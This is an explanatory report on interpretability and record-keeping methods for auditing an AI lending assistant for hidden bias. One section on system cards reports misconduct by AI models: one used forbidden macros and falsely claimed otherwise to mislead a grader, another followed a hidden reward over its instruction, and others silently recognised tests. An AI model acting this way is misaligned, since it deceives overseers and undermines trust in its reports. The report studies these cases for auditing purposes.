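| Model | Knowledge score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
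| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Even if the model had started with gaps of 11 points for both race and gender, and the edit had raised every group to the rate of the most favoured one, the average would have risen by only 11 points. A lender that edits its assistant in this way should treat the result as a new version and repeat its performance tests, because approving many more loans could be costly even if the approvals are fair.

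The bank could adapt the method to find out why clumsy English counts against applicants. It would find the direction for foreign birth from application forms that state a birthplace, neutralise it, and run the matched letters again. If the errors then matter less, the assistant was probably inferring a birthplace from them. A reviewer should also ask for an edit of the same size along a random direction. If that edit also reduces the effect of the errors, the first result is not evidence that the assistant inferred a birthplace.

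The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the tester thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to list the concepts in a model's activations without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from them:

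*z* = ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂), *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₁.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offsets *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as late payments or formal language.

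The penalty also makes features appear weaker than they are. If a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, training sets it to 0.9, because *z* = 0.9 minimises (1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z*. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposes a design to reduce such problems. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

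The reconstruction also loses information, and a small reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. If a bank searches an autoencoder's list of features for national origin and finds nothing, the model may still represent it. A reviewer should ask whether the autoencoder can find a property that the bank knows the model represents.

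Since an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model label them. It reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description. To score the description, testers mark words in other passages, some where the feature was active and some where it wasn't. They then ask a language model to identify the words where the feature was active, using only the description.

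A feature's label can fit the strongest examples and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive in many other cases the label describes. Suppose a feature labelled "writer born abroad" is active in 300 of 1,000 letters by foreign-born applicants and in 20 of 1,000 others. The label is right 94% of the time when the feature is active, but the feature misses 70% of the letters by foreign-born applicants. A reviewer should therefore ask for both figures, measured on the bank's own letters.

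High label scores can also come from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

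Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A feature labelled "errors in English" might likewise respond only to one common misspelling. The control is to repeat the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the bank's model and report the scores for both models, along with how many different words activate the feature.

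The most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders comes from practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways the training data didn't cover. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. Because of this and related work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simpler methods matched autoencoders at tasks such as finding misleading correlations in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recount that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they compared autoencoders with a strong alternative method.

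If a supplier offers an autoencoder feature as evidence, a reviewer should ask for a linear probe trained on the same labelled examples, and for both to be tested on unfamiliar data. The autoencoder may still suggest an influence nobody had considered, which the bank can test in other ways.

### Putting activations into words

Other methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed the word.

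A bank could ask such an oracle whether the assistant thinks an applicant was born abroad, but the answer might be wrong or vague. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that an oracle's first answer to the secret-word test was right 46.6% of the time. They then asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. They accepted an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. At those rates, the bank would get about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 cases with no answer out of every 1,000.

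The choice of measure also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it gave "yes" a higher score when the model was flattering the user, and its AUC was 0.83. A bank would miss this signal if it read only the written answers, and quoting only the AUC would let a supplier hide that those answers were no better than chance.

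An oracle can also guess the original text from the activations and then answer from that guess. If the letter contains obvious mistakes, any language model could guess that the writer was born abroad, whether or not the assistant made that inference. The control is to give another model the letter alone, ask it the same question, and credit the oracle only for what it adds to that model's answer. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle trained for one narrow task didn't beat a simple probe, so the bank should use a probe for a fixed question about birthplace.

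*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a question. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

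One of their cases resembles the clumsy letter. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then confirmed the explanation by finding faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They could not have confirmed it from the descriptions alone.

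The descriptions often include false details, and further training didn't make these errors less frequent. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows how often the claims about the model's thinking are false. A bank should use such descriptions to decide what to test, then run the test by changing the application.

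### Which reasoning is open to inspection

To find the pattern for "Spanish", Gurnee and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show which words the model is disposed to use, now or later, even if it never writes them.

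The words can reveal steps that the model leaves out of its answer. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the hidden step changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

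These patterns make up only a small part of what the model computes. About 25 of them are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest still affects the output. In one test, the model continued a text and broke its lines at the right width. This requires keeping track of the length, but no numbers appeared among the words. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length directly.

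The researchers also removed the ten most active patterns at each token to see which abilities depended on them. With the most extensive removal, accuracy on questions that need several steps fell almost to zero, and summaries and translations became much worse. The model still answered multiple-choice questions, classified the mood of a text and judged whether a sentence was grammatical almost as well as before.

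The last result matters for the clumsy letter. If the assistant combines an applicant's debts with her income and compares the result with a policy limit, the intermediate steps may well be readable. But it could detect bad grammar, and perhaps rate her lower for it, without any related word appearing. The bank therefore can't treat the absence of such words as evidence that her English didn't affect the recommendation. It should first check how often the method picks up an influence the bank knows is present, for example in applications where correcting the letter changes the recommendation.

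The same finding limits what the bank can learn by asking the assistant about itself. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the chosen item's representation with that of another item, either in the readable part or in the rest. Changing the readable part, about 7% of the representation, brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed the rest. The assistant may therefore be unable to report an influence that it processes outside the readable part, even if it answers honestly.

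The method has gaps even within the readable part. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The main experiments also used Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts, including two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work, but these responses do not replicate the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and a bank with its own open-weight model could run the same method on loan applications.

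### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use such methods in system cards, which report a new model's abilities and safety tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros (small stored programs) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its answer stating that it hadn't. Its visible output gave no reason for doing so, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic used this as evidence that the model was reasoning about how it would be graded without writing that reasoning down.

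The example supports that claim for one transcript, and the false details in other descriptions are a reason for caution. The researchers found stronger evidence of the same kind of behaviour in a simple test of Opus 4.6. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers led to a penalty, and applied the corresponding change to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

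Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also found them in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The measure can't show how strongly the model believed it was being tested, but it is useful for comparing sets of prompts.

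A bank that rents its assistant could ask the supplier to run this comparison on the bank's matched applications and on real ones. If the signs appear much more often in the matched applications, the assistant probably recognises the test. The bank can't find this out from a system card, because the developer wrote it without seeing the bank's prompts.

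## Tracing how an answer was computed

To support the claim that its assistant marks down clumsy letters because it infers a foreign birthplace, the bank needs evidence about the steps between the letter and the recommendation. Engineers can test whether the model uses this inference by changing its activations, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Engineers can also change activations to find where in the network a difference between two inputs takes effect, and sometimes to map the steps that follow.

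### Copying one activation

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls them the clean and the corrupted prompt. Here, the clean prompt is an application with a corrected covering letter, and the corrupted prompt is the same application with the clumsy original. An engineer runs both and saves the activations from the clean run. She then runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one list of activations, such as the one at the last token in layer 20, with the corresponding list from the clean run. The model computes the rest as usual.

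She measures the result with the logit difference, which is the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "decline", before the conversion to probabilities. Suppose it is 3.0 for the corrected letter, −1.0 for the clumsy one and 2.0 after the patch. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it removed the whole effect of the clumsy English. For this pair of letters, copying the activations removed three quarters of that effect.

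The engineer still doesn't know what the activations represent. They could represent bad grammar, carelessness or foreign birth. She also can't conclude that layer 20 computed this information, because its activations include the results of all earlier layers. A recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that this location accounts for 75% of the computation either, since a location in layer 15 that passes its information on to layer 20 might have the same recovery.

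The recovery figure also depends on the measure. If "approve" and "decline" are the only candidates, the three logit differences correspond to approval probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%, which give a recovery of 0.90. If the engineer only checks which word is more likely, the patch counts as a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, and trust the logit difference most when the results differ.

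But a patch that simply damages the model can also raise the logit difference. Suppose the clumsy letter gives "approve" a score of 10 and "decline" a score of 11, and the patch lowers these to 7 and 5 without changing any other word's score. The difference is 2.0 and recovery is 0.75, as before, but both words are less likely. The engineer should therefore also check each word's probability.

She should then patch in the opposite direction, from the clumsy run into the corrected one. The original patch tested whether the activations were sufficient to restore the clean answer, and the reverse tests whether they were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ when a later part of the network combines signals from two components, A and B:

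| How the later part uses A and B | Copy A from the clean run into the corrupted one | Copy A from the corrupted run into the clean one |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The clean answer is lost |
| Either is enough | The clean answer returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

An engineer who patches in only one direction may therefore miss A. Some models also have backup components that become active when another component fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a component that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

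Patching can find only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both applications come with the same credit policy, so this test can't locate where the model applies the policy. For that, the engineer would need two prompts that differ in their credit policy.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual practice as a sweep over many layers, token positions and pairs of prompts. With 40 layers and 500 tokens, a sweep takes 20,000 patches for each pair, and the patches that score best will probably do less well on other letters. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate exploration from confirmation. To confirm a suspected mechanism, the engineer tests it on a wide range of prompts, replacing all activations outside it with those from corrupted prompts. If the model still gives the clean answers, the mechanism is enough to produce them.

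### Mapping the steps for one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which of a model's internal features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method, developed at Anthropic, for making these graphs. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. A neuron in an MLP usually responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons is hard to read.

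The researchers replaced the MLPs with an imitation called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

For a given prompt, they kept the attention fixed as it was in the original model. The direct influence of one feature on another is then

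influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, much as an applicant's values, each multiplied by a coefficient, add up to her score on a scorecard. If a feature has an activation of 2.0 and its weight to the next feature is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the next feature's input.

The imitation isn't exact. In a test on a smaller model, its next token matched the model's about half the time, not counting tokens that were easy for the model to predict. For each prompt, the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, for whatever the features fail to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the imitation gives the same output as the original model, so a supplier can't cite the matching output as evidence that the graph is right.

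Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the answer, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand. For one prompt, they combined three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts.

The resulting graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the imitation. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for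 California, the model answered "Sacramento".

One of their medical cases is closer to what a bank would want to know. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. This is good evidence that the model made an unstated inference that changed its answer, as a foreign birthplace might in the lending case. But the woman's symptoms were textbook ones. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against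 each other.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The attribution graph shows two parallel paths instead:

| Path | What its features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
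| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The results of the two paths together determine the answer. For example, if "near 92" means between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features had the opposite effect. These results support the claim that the paths are separate.

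The new answers are harder to interpret. With the feature for "ends in 6" suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should produce 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into these numbers. A file that mentioned only the 98 would make the mechanism look better understood than it is.

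The model's written explanation justifies the answer because it describes a correct method of addition, but the model did not use that method to compute the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

Addition is also unusually easy to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. This revealed mistakes in the labels they had given features after reading sample texts. For example, they had thought the feature for "6 + 9" meant that the sum ended in 5. A bank would have much more trouble catching a wrong label on a feature for carelessness, because it can't list every letter that might strike a reader as careless.

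### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of the model's computation.

Some of the rest is in the error nodes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error was much larger on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They suspect that the transcoder works badly on text unlike its training data. A clumsy letter is far less strange than that prompt, but the bank should still check whether the error is larger for clumsy letters than for corrected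 ones. If it is, the graph is least complete for the letters the bank most wants to understand.

The graphs also leave out how the model directs its attention. When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found many cases in which this gap made the graphs essentially useless. A lending assistant also has to pick out the relevant facts from a long file, so the gap could easily affect graphs of its answers.

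The graphs also leave out inactive features. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people, and features for familiar names suppress this default. A good payment record might similarly suppress a feature for risk, and the graph for an approval wouldn't show that feature unless the engineers knew to add it.

The influences shown in the graphs predict the original model's behaviour only moderately well. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. The researchers usually reported results for the layer where the intervention had the largest effect, which makes the graphs look more accurate. Some of the checks couldn't fail,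 because the method holds the earlier layers at the values it predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

The work is slow. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and more to validate it. Anthropic mentions a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and a loan application may have thousands. At two hours each, 1,000 applications would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Each graph also explains only one token. If the assistant reasons in writing first, the graph for "decline" may lead back to a sentence in that reasoning, and the engineers would need more graphs to explain that sentence.

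### Automation in 2026

Researchers have since automated some of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. They also used the method to label 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text, and had another language model flag the interesting ones for people to review.

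This could save a bank much of the time that labelling takes. But in the capitals test, the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for, and nobody knows in advance what the right intermediate step is for a covering letter. The bank would still have to validate each mechanism by intervening in the model.

The tools have become easier to get. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes graphs and runs interventions, but only for models that already have transcoders. A bank might eventually do without transcoders. Arora and colleagues found that graphs of ordinary MLP neurons can be about as sparse as graphs of sparse-autoencoder features, according to *ADAG* (2026), which presents another method for describing graphs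 automatically. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly inferior to transcoder features, so a bank that uses neurons should check that it can interpret them.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

A mechanism that passes every test may be only one of many that would pass. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the usual tests similarly determine a unique explanation of a network, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively.

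They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

The researchers ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed. Of these parts, or circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

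They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that might carry out the steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the effect the procedure predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure, so interventions didn't settle which procedure the network used.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but multiple explanations remained.

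These networks are tiny compared with a language model. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is little evidence to separate one explanation from another. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

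Explanations can also differ harmlessly because they simplify a model in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that circuits are only one way to describe a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described some networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a sentence. Méloux and colleagues excluded such differences by comparing only explanations that were of the same type and contradicted each other.

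### When a useful description is enough

A bank can reply that its file doesn't have to contain the only correct explanation. The bank might claim that, for letters like those it receives, suppressing a certain group of features removes at least 80% of the effect of clumsy English on recommendations. If two circuit diagrams predict this, the bank can use either. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

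I see no problem with this reply for claims about prediction and control, but it fails if the bank's legal position depends on which explanation is true.

Suppose the suppressed features are active for both carelessness and foreign birth, because the two often occurred together in the training data. Suppressing them would remove the effect of clumsy English whether the model inferred carelessness or foreign birth, but only the second inference involves national origin. The engineers then need a test where the two explanations predict different results, such as stating a nearby birthplace in the letter.

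The reply also fails for claims that a model doesn't use some piece of information. If many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, finding one that doesn't involve national origin can't show that the model doesn't use it. The model might also have a backup component that uses national origin and becomes active only for some applications.

An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which one group of researchers raised this problem and another replied that the resulting explanation still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix the assistant, but not for a refusal letter, because US law requires the letter to state the factors the lender actually considered.

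### What to report about a traced mechanism

A reviewer can't judge a mechanism from its diagram, so the file should include the following. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Item | What the bank reports | Entry for the clumsy letters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | How it chose them, how many it tried to trace and how many gave a readable graph | 80 random applications from March, 20 readable |
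| Variance explained | How much of the variation in the activations the features reproduce on these prompts | 74% for clumsy letters, 81% for corrected ones |
| Held-out interventions | How often predictions written down in advance were right on new prompts | 43 of 50 |
| Baseline explanations | How often simpler explanations were right on the same prompts | Number of spelling mistakes: 29 of 50 |
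| Failures | Wrong predictions, unreadable graphs and effects that nobody can explain | 7 wrong predictions, 60 unreadable graphs |

The bank has to name its measure of completeness, because the same graph can score very differently on different measures. Ameisen and colleagues gave one graph a score of 0.80 for the share of input to its important nodes that came from features and tokens rather than errors. The same graph scored 0.61 on a stricter measure that rewards complete paths from the prompt to the answer. Another version of the graph, built with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 on the first measure and 0.37 on the second.

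The baseline matters because a simple rule may predict the results of the interventions as well as the traced mechanism does. If counting spelling mistakes had also been right in 43 of 50 cases, the traced mechanism would not have improved the bank's predictions. The bank should also suppress random features by the same amount, and repeat the analysis on a randomised copy of the model, as for feature labels.

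### Why one traced prompt does not document a model

The same model may do the same task in different ways. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for the rhyme word that were active before the line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They found such features in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Someone who traced only one poem could have concluded that the model plans its rhymes or that it doesn't, depending on the poem.

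One randomly chosen application is weak evidence of how common a mechanism is. If the mechanism operated in only 5% of applications, the bank would still have a 5% chance of finding it on the first try. If 20 randomly chosen applications all showed it, the bank could rule out a true share below about 86% at the 95% confidence level. But the 20 readable graphs in the table aren't a random sample, because they come only from applications where the method worked. If the mechanism was absent from all 60 unreadable cases, it operated in only a quarter of the 80 applications.

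Some mechanisms do carry over to other prompts. The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

A bank can test whether the traced letters are typical without tracing every application. Once engineers have found the features in a few letters, they can suppress the same features in all 1,000 matched applications, which takes computing time but little labour. Suppose correcting the letters originally changed 40 recommendations, and 5 changed when the bank reran the applications unaltered. If correcting the letters changes only 8 recommendations with the features suppressed, and suppressing random features instead makes little difference,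 the features probably account for most of the effect. If correcting the letters still changes 35 with the features suppressed, the traced letters were not typical.

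## Assembling and reviewing the file for a lending assistant

Every test of the assistant, from correcting a letter to suppressing a feature, requires an application that the bank can resubmit exactly as the assistant first received it. If the bank kept only the recommendation and its date, a reviewer who doubts a past refusal can't rerun the application with one fact changed, or tell whether the model, the instructions or the credit policy has changed since. The file therefore has to include a record of each decision as well as the test results.

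### What to record about each decision

| Item | What the bank stores | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact dated name, or a fingerprint of the weights if the bank runs the model itself | One product name can cover several versions |
| Full prompt | The whole text as sent, including the bank's instructions | A template doesn't show what filled it |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the program added, such as pages of the credit policy, in their original order | The policy may have changed since |
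| Tool calls | Each request the model made to other software, and the reply | A credit bureau may return a different score today |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit and software versions | Default settings change |
| Output | All the text the model returned, and the decision the program read from it | The program may have misread the text |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, which documents she opened, what she decided and why | A signature doesn't show that she reviewed anything |

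A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the code. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, kept records of this kind when they tested language models on financial tasks at IBM. They also stored the version of the document collection and the source of each passage, so that someone could replay an answer months later. They fixed the order in which retrieved passages enter the prompt, because otherwise the same question can produce different prompts.

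Test reports need the same care. Over a year of reviews, staff at BNP Paribas found that people wrote the reports after running the tests, so the reports could stop matching the tests when engineers repeated them. When one reviewer asked where a score of 0.50 came from, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers behind it. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes the dashboard the bank now uses, which attaches the identity of the run to every exported result. In a trial with ten participants, the assessment took an average of 56 seconds with the raw files and 30 with the dashboard, but everyone used the two in the same order and few were compliance reviewers. The dashboard sends the explainability requirement to named human reviewers instead of calculating a score, because the term has no agreed technical definition.

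### Logging duties in the EU and the US

The AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and notice when it has become risky or changed substantially. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so a lender has to choose which events to log.

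*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Neither article covers logs that only the supplier of the underlying model holds, so the bank has to do its own logging.

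A lender needs to keep records for more than six months. To test a claim about defaults within a year, it needs the record of each loan for at least that year. But the records contain details of people's finances, and data protection law discourages keeping them indefinitely, so the lender should state how long it keeps them and why.

According to the National Law Review, the US OCC's framework for examiners mentions records sufficient to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions but doesn't require them.

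A retention policy doesn't prove that the records exist. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mid-sized companies often can't show that their policy covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A reviewer can quickly check whether the records exist and can be retrieved by picking ten past decisions and asking for the complete records.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

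Even with complete records, the bank may not be able to reproduce an output. The same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, although many people expect otherwise because the computer then always picks the highest-scoring token. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a model with 235 billion weights and received 80 different answers. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, that 992 then continued one way and 8 another, and that the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

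The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A supplier's computers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that batch size keeps varying with the number of requests on the server. The bank can't control this because it depends on other customers' requests. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte.

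Fixing the seed, the starting value for the random-number generator, doesn't solve the problem because it makes the random draws repeatable but not the probabilities. Suppose the computer writes "decline" if the draw is below that word's probability, and the draw is 0.700005. If the probability is 0.70001 in one batch and 0.70000 in another, the recommendation changes. At temperature zero the computer makes no draws, so the seed has no effect.

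*MarginGate* (2026) found that these changes are rare for any single token and happen where two tokens have almost the same score. But longer answers are more likely to change. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, an answer of 20 tokens would change 0.2% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost 10% of the time. The output of an assistant that writes long reasoning before its recommendation is therefore harder to reproduce than that of one that returns a few numbers.

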